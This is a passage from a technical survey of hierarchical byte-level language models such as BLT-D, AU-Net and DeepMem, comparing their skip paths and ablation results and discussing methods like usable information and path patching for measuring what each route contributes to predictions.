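BLT-D writes a block of B bytes together by *discrete diffusion*. In this method, a model learns to restore text in which a mask symbol has replaced some of the bytes. During training, the decoder receives the ordinary text and a second sequence made of blocks. Each block begins where a patch begins and contains the next B bytes, even if they extend past the end of the patch. The training procedure picks a number t between 0 and 1 at random and masks each byte in the blocks with probability t. The loss on the blocks is

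L_mask = −(1/t) · Σ log p(masked byte | visible bytes in the block, all bytes before the block)

The factor 1/t makes up for the smaller number of masked bytes when t is low. The total loss is this masked-byte loss plus the usual next-byte loss on the ordinary text.

With B = 8 and the text "new product!", a block could contain "product!" with "r", "u" and "c" masked. The decoder restores them from the other five characters, the earlier text and the coarse vector for "new␣". Attention runs in both directions within a block, so the "d" can help restore the "r". All positions in the block use the same coarse vector, however far they are from the start.

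To generate text, BLT-D starts with a fully masked block of B bytes. The decoder predicts all B bytes at once and keeps those whose probability is above a threshold, such as 0.7, or only the most probable one if none qualifies. It repeats this until the block is full. The encoder and the global model process the new bytes only after that, so the global model runs once every B bytes.

The resulting text takes fewer resources to generate but is worse. Kallini and colleagues also tested a version with verification, which checks each draft against the same model's ordinary next-byte predictions and keeps only what the model would have written one byte at a time. The table gives results for the 3B models, with a threshold of 0.7 for unverified text. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference.

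| Model | Global passes, unverified French | French to English (BLEU), unverified | French to English (BLEU), verified | MBPP, unverified | MBPP, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLT-D, B = 4 | 128 | 38.1 | 38.9 | 26.0 | 27.2 |
| BLT-D, B = 8 | 64 | 37.1 | 38.7 | 20.8 | 27.0 |
| BLT-D, B = 16 | 32 | 34.1 | 35.2 | 15.8 | 19.0 |

The ordinary BLT scored 40.7 on the French task, using 308 global passes, and 29.6 on MBPP. This model and a verified BLT-D both write the text that their next-byte predictions favour, so the difference between their scores comes from training. Learning to fill in blocks evidently makes those predictions worse. Unverified BLT-D scores lower than verified BLT-D because it accepts the drafts without checking them.

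For blocks of eight on MBPP, training accounts for 2.6 points and unverified drafts for 6.2. For blocks of sixteen on French, training accounts for 5.5 points and drafts for only 1.2. Drafts lower the scores because the coarse vector isn't refreshed within the block and because bytes filled in during the same step can't depend on each other, as in the "cat" and "dog" example. The experiments don't separate these two causes.

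### Drafting with the ordinary decoder

A third method, *BLT-S*, comes closer to testing the ordinary skip path. It uses a standard BLT without extra training. The decoder writes k bytes one after another, using the last available coarse vector throughout and ignoring where new patches would normally start. The whole model then processes the draft with new patches and fresh coarse vectors, and computes the byte it would have produced at each position. The method keeps the draft up to the first mismatch and replaces the mismatched byte with the whole model's output. If every byte matches, it adds one byte to the end of the draft.

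All the tests used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable byte, so the final text and the scores are identical to those of the ordinary BLT. The table shows the share of drafted bytes that passed verification in the 3B model, with the average number per draft in brackets.

| Task | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | 94.9% (3.8) | 87.2% (7.0) | 69.9% (11.2) |
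| German to English | 95.7% (3.8) | 87.8% (7.0) | 70.2% (11.2) |
| HumanEval | 98.7% (3.9) | 96.0% (7.7) | 88.0% (14.1) |
| MBPP | 98.2% (3.9) | 94.8% (7.6) | 84.4% (13.5) |

With drafts of sixteen bytes, the decoder thus produced 11 to 14 acceptable bytes without a new global pass. The number of global passes fell from 308 to 87 on French and from 222 to 37 on MBPP. Estimated memory traffic on MBPP dropped by 77%. These counts are consistent with two global passes per round, one to prepare the draft and one to verify it. The 1B model, which has a decoder of the same size, had similar acceptance rates, between 67.5% and 88.9% for k = 16.

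Rejecting one byte also discards every byte after it, so these rates understate how often the two predictions agree. If the chance of agreement were the same at each position, the French figures would correspond to about 98% agreement per byte for k = 4, 97% for k = 8 and 96% for k = 16. Agreement declines slowly as the coarse vector gets older.

In these tests, the ordinary BLT refreshed its coarse vector more often than its average training patch of four bytes would suggest. It made 308 global passes for 512 bytes of French output, or one every 1.7 bytes, and on MBPP it made one every 1.2 bytes. With drafts of sixteen bytes, each round yields about 12 bytes of French output, including the corrected byte. The ordinary BLT would have run its global model about seven times over those 12 bytes, and most of those passes wouldn't have changed the chosen byte.

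### What an acceptance rate measures

An acceptance rate measures how often a decoder with an old coarse vector picks the same byte as one with up-to-date vectors. It doesn't measure what the skip path can predict alone, because the old vector still contains everything the global model had computed about the text before the draft, including any forecast of the next few words. In translation, the source sentence is already in the prompt, so a single coarse vector might contain much of the next phrase.

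Some of the agreement is also automatic, because if a draft starts at a patch border, verification uses the same coarse vector as drafting up to the next border. In the example, a draft of "product!" after "new␣" would always have its first seven bytes accepted, because the ordinary BLT doesn't refresh the vector until "product" is complete. Only the "!" can show whether a fresh vector would make a difference. The patches in these experiments are short, so this affects only the first byte or two of most drafts, but it would affect more with eight-byte patches.

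Greedy decoding also makes old coarse vectors look better because the text so far completely determines the next sixteen bytes. As the model writes those bytes, they add no new information in principle, even if they make the next prediction much easier to compute. In text written by a person, the recent bytes contain information that an earlier coarse vector couldn't have included. Generated text also tends to be predictable, and Kallini and colleagues found that BLT-D needed fewer decoder passes when its output was repetitive. Each model produced outputs of fixed length, 512 bytes for translation, which is longer than most single sentences, so the averages probably include text written after the translation itself.

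Forecasts can extend quite far. In the verified version of BLT-D with B = 16, the decoder can fill in the whole block in one step, before any byte of the draft is available. On French, 60.3% of these bytes passed verification, or 9.7 per draft. BLT-S, whose decoder can read each byte it has drafted, had 11.2 accepted per draft. The models and their outputs differ, so the gap doesn't measure how much the recent bytes contribute. But a large share of the accepted bytes evidently doesn't depend on reading earlier bytes in the draft.

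Acceptance also depends only on the most probable byte. If a fresh coarse vector raises the probability of the right byte from 0.4, already the highest of any byte, to 0.9, the draft passes either way, even though the loss on that byte falls from 1.32 bits to 0.15. Kallini and colleagues don't report the loss in bits with old coarse vectors. They also don't report results for drafts made with an uninformative coarse vector, which would show how well the decoder predicts from the bytes alone.

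## AU-Net and DeepMem: skips at every level and an exact copy of the bytes

BLT has one global model and one skip path around it. AU-Net (Autoregressive U-Net) extends the hierarchy beyond single words, with up to four levels and a skip at every level except the deepest. Information can therefore bypass the deepest level but still pass through other coarse levels. *From Bytes to Ideas* (Videau, Youbi Idrissi et al., 2025) reports training versions with up to 8 billion parameters. DeepMem, a much smaller model with eight levels, adds a separate stream that preserves an exact code for each byte.

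### Words, pairs of words and groups of four

AU-Net's first stage runs on bytes and its second on words. The third has one vector for every two words and the fourth one for every four, or fewer at the end of a sentence. A fixed text pattern finds the ends of words. Other rules for splitting the text would also work, as long as later bytes never change an earlier split. Otherwise the model couldn't split text the same way when generating it as when processing existing text.

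A three-stage model works as follows:

1. Three byte-level layers compute a vector of 512 numbers for every byte. Their attention covers only a window of recent bytes.
2. The model selects the vector at the end of each word, and a linear layer widens it to 2,048 numbers. Three word-level layers process the results.
3. The model selects the vector at the end of every second word and widens it to 3,072 numbers. The 18 layers of the third stage, which form the global model, process this shorter sequence.
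4. Upsampling copies each output to the next two words, using a different learned matrix for each position. The model adds the word-level vectors from step 2, and three more word-level layers process the sums.
5. Upsampling copies each word-level result to the bytes of the next word. The model adds the byte-level vectors from step 1, and three last byte-level layers prepare the next-byte prediction.

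With s¹ and s² for the vectors from steps 1 and 2, g for the global model's output and D² for the word-level layers in step 4, the two sums are

z² = s² + Up(g)
z¹ = s¹ + Up(D²(z²))

They have the same form as the sums in the two-stage H-Net, but without H-Net's learned matrices on the skips. Each skip avoids every stage deeper than its own:

| Skip carries | Stages it avoids with three stages | Stages it avoids with four stages |
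|---|---|---|
| byte vectors | words, pairs | words, pairs, groups of four |
| word vectors | pairs | pairs, groups of four |
| vectors for pairs of words | – | groups of four |

Suppose a three-stage model has read "new product sold we" and must predict the first "l" of "well". The global model last ran at the end of "product␣", so its output can't reflect any later text. The word-level skip supplies "sold␣", and the byte-level skip supplies "we". The word "sold" has passed through several word-level layers before it affects the prediction, but it hasn't yet reached the global model, the third stage, which uses about 70% of the total computation.

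With each extra stage, the deepest vectors lag further behind the current byte. If every word had six bytes, including its space, the mean lag would be 2.5 bytes with two stages, 5.5 with three and 11.5 with four. Videau and colleagues present this as a benefit because the deeper stages have to predict several words ahead, while the other stages can handle spelling. But the skips then have to supply more of the recent text.

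Most of the capacity for this is at the word level. The listed layer sizes imply that the three-stage model's six byte-level layers have only about 20 million of its 2.5 billion parameters, while its six word-level layers have about 310 million. Byte-level attention is also limited to a window, whereas word-level attention covers the whole context, so the word-level skip can carry information about distant text around the global model.

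### What AU-Net's ablations test

Videau and colleagues compared models with two, three and four stages trained on the same text, equivalent to about 370 billion tokens. Compute is in units of 10²¹ operations. TriviaQA tests factual knowledge.

| Model | Parameters | Compute | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-based transformer | 1.8 billion | 4 | 70.2 | 27.0 | 37.2 |
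| AU-Net, two stages | 1.3 billion | 3 | 69.9 | 28.8 | 32.5 |
| AU-Net, three stages | 2.5 billion | 4 | 72.9 | 28.0 | 39.1 |
| AU-Net, four stages | 4.2 billion | 5 | 73.7 | 31.7 | 35.5 |

The third stage improves HellaSwag by 3.0 points and TriviaQA by 6.6. The fourth improves MMLU but lowers TriviaQA. Videau and colleagues suggest this may be because deeper hierarchies need more training data. Each added stage also brings more parameters and computation, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

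In shorter runs, on the equivalent of 60 billion tokens, the team varied the share of a three-stage model's layers that were global. HellaSwag rose from 65.3 with a quarter of the layers global to 66.0 with half and 67.4 with three quarters. The byte level always had three layers, so the extra global layers replaced layers in the word-level skip path. Moving layers this way did no harm, but part of the gain may come from size, because global layers are wider.

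The upsampling experiments come closer to testing what the skips can do without direct help from the coarse stream. *Simple* upsampling, as in SpaceByte, puts each coarse vector back only at the position it came from. With two stages, it scored 62.9 on HellaSwag, compared with 63.5 for the position-specific matrices and 64.2 for plain repetition. These differences are small given the 95% confidence intervals of about ±0.9 points.

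With three stages, however, simple upsampling scored 60.6 and the position-specific matrices scored 66.0. On TriviaQA, the scores were 13.3 and 18.7. Information from the global model now has to spread through attention twice to reach the middle of a word, first between words and then between bytes, where only three layers are available. The larger drop suggests that the local layers depend on this information and can't easily retrieve it by themselves.

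Videau and colleagues don't report a model without skips, so, as with Hourglass, the contribution of the skip paths remains unmeasured.

### The carrier and the lifting step

AU-Net, like the earlier designs that put encoder states on the skip path, retains byte identity only if the encoder's vectors preserve it. *Going Deeper With Memories* (Khadangi, 2026) describes DeepMem, which preserves byte identity in a separate stream, the *carrier*, so that its other stream, the *semantic stream*, can discard detail.

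Both streams halve in length at each level, from 2,048 positions to 16, so each position at the deepest level covers 128 bytes. The semantic stream starts with 1,024 numbers per byte and ends with 128 numbers for each group of 128 bytes. The carrier starts with eight numbers per byte, one for each bit, with +1 for a one and −1 for a zero. Its vectors double in width at each level, so it keeps eight numbers per byte throughout and ends with 1,024 for each group of 128 bytes.

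The *lifting step* combines two neighbouring carrier vectors, a and b. Lifting comes from signal processing, where it serves to split a signal into a coarse part c and a detail part d that together lose nothing:

d = b − P(a)
c = a + U(d)

P is a small learned network that predicts b from a, and U is another that adjusts a in light of the error. The carrier at the next level is c and d joined end to end. The inverse recovers the original vectors in the opposite order:

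a = c − U(d)
b = d + P(a)

In the word "new", for example, the lowest three bits of "n" are 0, 1 and 1, and those of "e" are 1, 0 and 1. Let P and U both multiply by one half.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier for "n" | a | (−1, 1, 1) |
| Carrier for "e" | b | (1, −1, 1) |
| Detail | d = b − a/2 | (1.5, −1.5, 0.5) |
| Coarse part | c = a + d/2 | (−0.25, 0.25, 1.25) |
| Recover "n" | c − d/2 | (−1, 1, 1) |
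| Recover "e" | d + a/2 | (1, −1, 1) |

The inverse works for any P and U, even if neither is invertible, because it recomputes the quantity that the forward step added or subtracted and then undoes the addition or subtraction. Rounding can introduce small errors. In DeepMem, P and U both output zero at the start of training, so c = a and d = b.

The carrier preserves everything, but the decoder may not receive all of it. In Khadangi's equations, the decoder never runs the inverse. It receives the carrier at each level through a learned map of rank 64, whose output can vary in at most 64 independent directions. That is enough for the eight numbers per byte at the top level, but not for the 512 numbers per position at the deepest level where the decoder uses the carrier. At the top level, the carrier gives the decoder only the identity of the current byte. The encoder's skip also starts from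 an embedding of that byte, so the carrier mainly ensures that the encoder can't lose this information.

### A gate on top of the encoder skip

The decoder moves back up one level at a time. A linear layer turns each coarse vector, or *parent*, into two vectors for the level above. Under the timing rule, the second position can use its own parent, but the first has to use the previous parent. Over seven levels, the deepest vector therefore lags by 0 to 127 bytes, averaging 63.5.

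The skips at the intermediate levels fill most of this gap. Suppose the model has read 100 bytes since the last boundary between groups of 128. The deepest vector reflects none of them. The skip one level up covers the first 64, and each of the next three covers the first 96. The last four bytes are covered only by the top three levels, where each position spans four, two or one bytes.

At each position, the decoder joins the encoder skip s, the coarse parent u and the mapped carrier k into one vector v, and computes

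v = [s; u; k]
y = Norm(s + σ(W_g v) ⊙ W_m v)

The update adds a gated change to s. The proposed change is W_m v, and the gate σ(W_g v) has a value between 0 and 1 for each channel. The symbol ⊙ means that the two are multiplied channel by channel. If a channel of s is 1.0 and the proposed change is 0.8, a gate of 0.1 gives 1.08 before normalisation and a gate of 0.9 gives 1.72. If all gates were near zero, the decoder would continue from the skip alone. BLT's decoder also starts from the encoder state.

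A high gate value wouldn't prove that the coarse stream matters at that position, because W_m v mixes all three inputs and a large change could come from the carrier or from s. Khadangi doesn't report gate values for trained models.

So many shifts and skips make it easy to break the timing rule by accident. To test for leaks, Khadangi changed every byte after each of the 2,048 possible points and checked whether the outputs before that point changed. The earlier outputs changed by at most 0.000005, which is within rounding error, while later outputs changed by up to 5.5. The tested network was an untrained variant of DeepMem with additional connections between levels, so the test covers the structure it shares with the final model but not the final configuration.

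### Results at 100 million parameters

Khadangi trained DeepMem and four other designs, each with about 100 million parameters, on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Stack-smol consists of program code, and FLORES covers eight languages. The scores are in bits per byte, and the spread reported for FineWeb-Edu is over three random seeds.

| Model | FineWeb-Edu | PG-19 | Stack-smol | FLORES |
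|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat transformer | 1.0457 ± 0.019 | 1.4635 | 2.4474 | 2.0082 |
| Flat fast-weight network | 1.0187 ± 0.008 | 1.4956 | 2.9558 | 2.0599 |
| BLT | 1.0336 ± 0.009 | 1.5920 | 2.6138 | 2.0233 |
| AU-Net | 1.0319 ± 0.006 | 1.4885 | 2.4894 | 2.0077 |
| DeepMem without refinement | 1.0145 ± 0.010 | 1.4462 | 2.5021 | 1.9758 |
| DeepMem | 1.0134 ± 0.008 | 1.4402 | 2.4854 | 1.9694 |

*Refinement* runs one layer twice, with the same parameters, on the 16 deepest semantic vectors and adds the layer's results to those vectors before the decoder uses them. Leaving it out raises the loss on FineWeb-Edu by 0.0011 bits, far less than the spread of about 0.01.

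The comparison shows that two more passes over the deepest vectors add little at this scale, but the decoder may still use the coarse stream. The refinement layer has only 69,280 parameters, less than 0.1% of the model. Without it, the encoder still compresses the text through all seven steps, and the decoder still receives a coarse parent at every level. Testing whether the decoder needs the deepest vectors at all would require removing or replacing them.

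The carrier ablation is similarly narrow. One variant doesn't feed the carrier into the semantic stream and scores 1.0141. It also lacks refinement, so it should be compared with the score without refinement, 1.0145, and the difference is again negligible. The decoder still receives the carrier in this variant, and the semantic stream has its own byte embeddings, so the result doesn't show that an exact copy of the bytes is useless.

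The choice of layer has a much larger effect. DeepMem's encoder uses *fast-weight* layers, which store information about earlier input in a fixed-size memory, much like the Mamba-2 layers in H-Net. Replacing them with attention raised the unrefined model's loss from 1.0145 to 1.0613, an increase larger than DeepMem's whole lead over the flat transformer. A flat network of fast-weight layers had a loss of 1.0187, within 0.006 bits of DeepMem. Most of the lead on FineWeb-Edu therefore seems to come from the fast-weight layers and not from the hierarchy. On the other three datasets, the flat fast-weight network does clearly worse than DeepMem, but the hierarchy may not be the only reason, because DeepMem also uses attention in its decoder.

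The comparison with AU-Net and BLT is also less reliable than the small spreads suggest. Khadangi trained all the models with a peak learning rate of 0.0003. Videau and colleagues fitted a formula for AU-Net's best learning rate, 6.6 · C^(−0.176), where C is the training compute. For a run of this size, the formula gives roughly 0.003, ten times the rate Khadangi used. DeepMem might also improve at a higher rate, so its ranking with better-tuned learning rates is uncertain.

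A single author developed DeepMem and tested it at one size with one training budget. The paper describes its runs inconsistently, with three seeds per model in the main text but only one run for each ablated configuration in the appendix. In evaluation, DeepMem processed text at 81% of the flat transformer's speed, despite its shorter sequences.

On code, DeepMem's loss is 0.038 bits higher than the flat transformer's, although the spread on code is at least 0.034 for both models. A variant without refinement that passes features from every level directly to the byte level scored 2.4082, better than both. The same change made almost no difference on FineWeb-Edu and raised the loss on FLORES by about 0.009 bits.

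## How much the skip path can carry and how to measure what it does carry

The skip paths of these models differ in what they carry, how far back they reach and how the coarse vector joins them.

| Model | What the skip path carries | Reach | How the coarse vector joins it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourglass | encoder states | whole context | added at every byte, or fetched by attention |
| MegaByte (basic) | embeddings of single bytes | at most 7 bytes, all in the current patch | a different piece added at each byte |
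| HAT (2025 version) | embeddings of single bytes | current word | placed before the word's bytes, fetched by attention |
| Maliyawala and Lisal's model | embeddings of single bytes | 127 bytes | combined with the embedding by a linear layer |
| SpaceByte (smaller books model) | encoder states | 8,177 bytes | added at selected bytes only |
| H-Net | encoder states times a learned matrix | whole text, through a fixed-size memory | added at every byte |
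| BLT (1B) | encoder states | 5,118 bytes | cross-attention before every decoder layer |
| AU-Net | vectors from every level except the deepest | a window for bytes, the whole context for words | added at each level |
| DeepMem | encoder states and the carrier | whole text, through a fixed-size memory | gated update |

The table describes what the connections allow. Estimating how much of a prediction could come from the skip path requires different methods from measuring how much does in a trained model.

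### Capacity

In the Large version of H-Net, each local vector has 1,024 numbers. Each global vector has 1,536, but Hwang and colleagues pass only the first 1,024 to the decoder. Over an average patch of 4.8 bytes, the skip path therefore delivers about 4,900 numbers, while the coarse stream delivers 1,024 and repeats them. In the XL version, each global vector has 2,048 numbers, but the decoder still receives only 1,024 of them.

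BLT passes on the whole coarse vector. The table assumes patches of 4.5 bytes for both BLT models.

| Model | Numbers per patch, skip path | Numbers per patch, coarse stream | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-Net Large | 4,915 | 1,024 | 4.8 |
| H-Net XL | 4,813 | 1,024 | 4.7 |
| BLT 1B | 4,608 | 2,048 | 2.3 |
| BLT 8B | 5,760 | 4,096 | 1.4 |

These counts are a poor guide to how much information each route carries. In Maliyawala and Lisal's model, the skip path also delivers 1,024 numbers per byte, but they always form one of 256 possible embeddings, so four embeddings carry at most 32 bits. The coarse vector also has 1,024 numbers. At 16 bits each, they could in principle hold 16,384 bits, enough to store all 2,048 bytes of a training sequence. A trained network is unlikely to pack its vectors so tightly, but the count doesn't rule it out.

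A prediction also needs very little of this capacity. At H-Net's loss of 0.755 bits per byte, a 4.8-byte patch contains only about 3.6 bits that the model failed to predict.

The learned matrix on H-Net's skip path could limit what the path carries more tightly than the width of the vectors does, if training left the matrix with a low rank. Hwang and colleagues have released their trained models, so anyone can compute this rank and compare the average length of the skip term with that of the coarse term. But even a long skip term that spans many directions could consist largely of features that the decoder does not use.

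### What the coarse vector adds

Let X be the next byte, S everything the skip path has delivered so far, and C the coarse vectors. The entropy H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits. *Mutual information* is the amount by which another variable reduces this uncertainty for an ideal predictor:

I(X; S) = H(X) − H(X | S)
I(X; C | S) = H(X | S) − H(X | S, C)

The second line gives what C adds for a predictor that already has S.

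The global model computes C from the encoder's vectors. If S includes all of those vectors, anyone with S could compute C, so I(X; C | S) = 0. This is a case of the *data-processing inequality*, the theorem that processing a signal can't increase the information it contains about something else. The argument applies to Hourglass, whose decoder can attend to every encoder state. It also applies to H-Net as long as the learned matrix loses no information, because the skip path has delivered a vector for every byte of the text.

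In models whose local layers have a shorter reach, such as the 8B BLT and basic MegaByte, the coarse vector can also add information about bytes beyond that reach.

Within the reach, the global model contributes computation. Suppose the text is "37 × 43 = " and the next bytes are "1591". The answer follows from the bytes already read, so an ideal predictor with access to S has no uncertainty about it. A decoder with a few small layers may be unable to multiply. If it gives the nine possible first digits equal probability, its loss on the first "1" is log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits. If the global model does the multiplication and C carries the result, the loss drops almost to zero, even though C adds no information in Shannon's sense.

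Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that does count such a contribution. They fix a class V of allowed predictors and ask how well the best of them can do with a representation R:

H_V(X | R) = lowest average of −log₂ f(X | R) over all predictors f in V
I_V(R → X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X | R)

I_V is the *usable information* in R. It equals mutual information if V contains every possible function. If V contains only networks with the size and layout of the local decoder, processing R can increase I_V, so C can contain more usable information for the decoder than the encoder states it is computed from.

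The result depends on V. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained a flat byte-level transformer with a billion parameters and no patches or global model. The transformer's losses on individual bytes have almost the same distribution as those of BLT and H-Net models of similar size. A coarse vector probably adds little to predictors that large, because they can do the computation themselves. H-Net's local networks have only about 50 million parameters and would depend on the vector far more.

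You can estimate usable information by training a decoder on R and measuring its loss on new text. Training may not find the best predictor in V, so apart from sampling error, the measured loss is at least H_V(X | R). If the loss with no input is known accurately, the improvement over it is a lower bound on usable information. The difference in loss between two trained decoders is less certain, because either may be further from its optimum. The prediction layer that Zheng and colleagues attach to their encoder is a probe of this kind, with a very small V.

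### Why the bypass has no single share

To divide the credit between the routes, you need four losses. Let L(S, C) be the loss with both routes, L(S) and L(C) the losses with one route each, and L(∅) the loss with neither. The two routes together are worth L(∅) − L(S, C). The value of the skip path depends on whether it comes first or second:

- Added first, it is worth L(∅) − L(S), which corresponds to I(X; S).
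- Added after the coarse stream, it is worth L(C) − L(S, C), which corresponds to I(X; S | C).

Suppose the next byte is one of the eight letters from "a" to "h", all equally likely, so that L(∅) is 3 bits. Each letter has a three-digit binary code, from 000 for "a" to 111 for "h". The skip path supplies the first two digits and the coarse stream supplies the last two. If the letter is "f", or 101, the skip path alone narrows the choice to "e" or "f", and the coarse stream alone narrows it to "b" or "f".

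| Routes available | Loss | Reduction from 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 3 bits | – |
| skip path only | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| coarse stream only | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| both | 0 bits | 3 bits |

Both routes supply the middle digit. The skip path contributes 2 bits if it is credited with that digit and 1 bit if it isn't, so its share is between one third and two thirds. Averaging these two cases gives each route 1.5 bits, which is its Shapley value from game theory, but this split is a convention rather than a fact about the model.

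Removing either route alone from this model raises the loss by only 1 bit, so the two increases add up to 2 of the 3 bits. The model may therefore make substantial use of the skip path even if removing it has a small effect.

The two routes can also carry more information together than they do separately. Suppose the coarse vector forecasts either "on" or "no", and the skip path supplies only the number of letters read so far. Over both positions and both words, the next letter is "o" half the time. Neither the forecast nor the position alone helps predict the next letter, but together they determine it. The skip path therefore contributes 0 bits if it is counted first and 1 bit if it is counted after the coarse vector. So I(X; S | C) is the lower limit on the skip path's share, and I(X; S) the upper limit, only when the overlap between the routes outweighs such combined effects.

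Real decoders need some information that depends on combining the global model's output with the skip path, and some that either route may supply. For example, a prediction from the global model that the next word is "product" helps only if the decoder also knows how much of the word it has already read, but the topic of the text may come from either route.

### Replacing the coarse vector

The simplest test on a trained model is to set the coarse vectors C to zero before they reach the decoder, leave the skip path unchanged and measure how much the loss rises. C has to be zeroed at every byte, because the decoder's states for earlier bytes also contain coarse information, and attention or memory can carry it forward. Zeroing C only at the current byte would leave much of that information in place.

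Most decoders never received a zero vector in training, so part of the rise may come from the unfamiliar input. A further complication in H-Net is that the decoder's layers normalise their input and would scale up the skip term once it was alone.

Maliyawala and Lisal's model is a partial exception. Its first patch has no earlier patch to draw on and always gets a zero vector, so the decoder has learned to predict with zeros, but only for the first four bytes of a sequence. The decoder may also have learned to treat a zero vector as a sign that the sequence has just started.

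Replacing C with its average over many texts keeps what those texts have in common and removes what is specific to the current text. This is often a better baseline than zero. However, averaging vectors that point in different directions gives an unusually short vector, which may be just as far from the decoder's usual inputs as zero is. Rescaling the average corrects its length but not its direction.

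A coarse vector taken from another text has a realistic length and direction, but it carries a forecast for the wrong text. Suppose the decoder could give the true byte a probability of 1/2 from the skip path alone, for a loss of 1 bit, and the wrong forecast lowers that probability to 1/64. The loss is then 6 bits, and the extra 5 bits measure how much the wrong forecast worsened the prediction. Swapping vectors is a good test of whether a decoder responds to the coarse stream at all, but it tends to overstate how much the decoder depends on that stream.

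If the skip path's reach has a hard limit, you can measure its contribution by changing the text instead of the vectors. In Maliyawala and Lisal's model, if you change only text before the last 127 bytes, the skip path delivers exactly what it did before, so any change in the prediction must come through the coarse stream. To test the skip path, you can change only the bytes too recent to affect the current coarse vector. Both tests use ordinary text, so unfamiliar vectors aren't a problem. These tests don't show how the model uses the roughly 124 bytes in between, which both routes can supply.

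### Cutting the skip path

One can also remove S and keep C, for instance by setting H-Net's learned matrix to zero. The loss will certainly rise, because the recent bytes can reach the decoder only through S. In BLT, the byte states also determine what the decoder's cross-attention takes from the coarse vector, so removing them would damage both routes and the experiment would overstate the importance of the skip path.

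Blocking only the older bytes and keeping the recent ones is more informative. Maliyawala and Lisal's decoder has two attention layers, so narrowing each layer's window from 64 positions to w shortens the decoder's reach to 2w − 1 bytes. With w = 2, the decoder can still reach three bytes, the most the model ever has to supply without the global model. A higher loss would suggest that the decoder had been using its direct access to older bytes, even though the global model had also processed them. The narrower windows also cut off coarse information in the decoder's earlier states, so a control experiment should remove only that information.

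Character-manipulation tasks may suit this test better than ordinary text. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, found that flat byte-level models consistently beat hierarchical ones at manipulating characters. They ablated attention and feedforward layers separately and found that attention between bytes was the main reason. Cutting off older bytes is therefore likely to affect tasks such as reversing a word or replacing a letter, even if the average loss hardly changes.

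Which older bytes remain may also matter. Wang and colleagues had their flat model copy strings of several words with the spaces removed. In its middle layers, attention concentrated on a few positions near the ends of the original words, and several consecutive output bytes used the same positions. If a hierarchical model's local layers work similarly, blocking just those positions could do as much damage as blocking all the older bytes.

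### Training without one of the routes

A new model trained without the skip path or without the global model, as in MegaByte's component ablation, never receives unfamiliar inputs. Its loss estimates L(C) or L(S), which measures what a route can supply, not how much the original model relied on that route.

A compromise is to freeze the encoder and the global model and train only a new decoder on one of the routes. This leaves the original model's representations unchanged, and the new decoder's loss shows how much usable information they contain. However, the new decoder may rely on features that the original one ignored, so the result does not establish what the original decoder used.

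### Path patching

*Path patching* changes the value on one connection and leaves all the others as they were. This suits the skip path, because the same encoder state goes both to the decoder and to the global model. Suppose a text mentions Anna and later reaches a point where her name should follow:

1. Make a second version of the text with "Emma" in place of "Anna", which has the same length.
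2. Run the model on both versions. Store the skip states s and coarse vectors c from the original, and s′ and c′ from the altered text.
3. Run the decoder with s′ and c. The change in its prediction is the *direct effect*, which comes through the skip path.
4. Run it with s and c′. This gives the *indirect effect*, which comes through the global model.
5. Run it with s′ and c′ to get the total effect.

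With f(s, c) as the log₂ probability of the true byte, the effects are

direct = f(s, c) − f(s′, c)
indirect = f(s, c) − f(s, c′)
total = f(s, c) − f(s′, c′)

The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Suppose the decoder gives "A" a probability of 0.98 if both routes carry "Anna", 0.5 if they disagree and 0.02 if both carry "Emma". The direct and indirect effects are then 0.97 bits each, but the total effect is 5.6 bits. The remaining 3.7 bits appear only when both routes change together. Measuring only the direct effect would therefore make the skip path seem to matter little, and measuring only the indirect effect would do the same for the global model.

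In H-Net the encoder states also determine the patch borders, so the borders are a third path from the name to the prediction. The experimenter has to keep the borders fixed or choose replacements that don't move them. The same applies to BLT, where the entropy model sets the borders. If the decoder attends to earlier bytes, the experimenter also has to patch the values at every position it can reach. Otherwise the original name will still reach the prediction through the decoder's earlier states.

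### Splitting the results by position

Loss varies widely from byte to byte. Wang and colleagues measured it in several trained models and report the share of bytes with losses below or above certain levels. Because the subword model predicts tokens, they divide each token's loss evenly among its bytes.

| Model | At most 0.001 bits | At most 0.1 bits | Over 4 bits | Over 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
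| BLT 1B | 25.7% | 59.2% | 6.62% | 0.730% |
| H-Net XL, one-stage | 22.5% | 55.8% | 7.53% | 0.878% |
| Flat byte model, 1B | 23.3% | 56.6% | 7.43% | 0.822% |
| Subword model, 1B | 1.5% | 16.3% | 2.35% | 0.218% |

These shares limit how much each group can contribute to the average loss. In BLT, the 7% of bytes with losses over 4 bits contribute at least 0.29 bits to the average, while the 59% with losses of at most 0.1 bits contribute no more than 0.034. The first group therefore accounts for at least eight times as much of the loss as the second. In H-Net the ratio is at least ten.

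An intervention could double the loss on all of BLT's easy bytes and raise the average loss by at most 0.034 bits, while adding one bit to the loss on each hard byte would raise it by 0.066 bits. Measures that count every byte equally, such as the acceptance rates of Kallini and colleagues, have the opposite bias. A decoder with an old coarse vector can get most bytes right while failing on many of those that carry the information.

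Other evidence suggests that many of the hard bytes are at the start of a patch, though the table doesn't record their positions. The entropy rule of Pagnoni and colleagues starts a new patch where the next byte is uncertain. Wang and colleagues found high losses concentrated near the borders of the units that their flat model seems to form. When they averaged that model's losses over the bytes of each subword token, the distribution was close to the subword model's. A typical token therefore seems to combine a hard byte with several easy ones. MegaByte's loss instead rises towards the end of its patches, but its patch borders don't depend on the text.

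Position also affects what an intervention measures. At the first byte of a patch there are no recent bytes, so if blocking the skip path raises the loss there by more than unfamiliar input would explain, the decoder must have relied on older bytes or encoder features. At the last byte, the same intervention also removes the recent bytes, so averaging over the patch mixes the two effects.

Suppose the five bytes of a patch have losses of 2.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 bits (these figures are invented), and removing the coarse vector adds 1.5 bits to the first byte's loss and 0.05 bits to each of the others. The average loss rises by 0.34 bits, but the first byte accounts for 88% of the total increase, and the other four predictions barely change.

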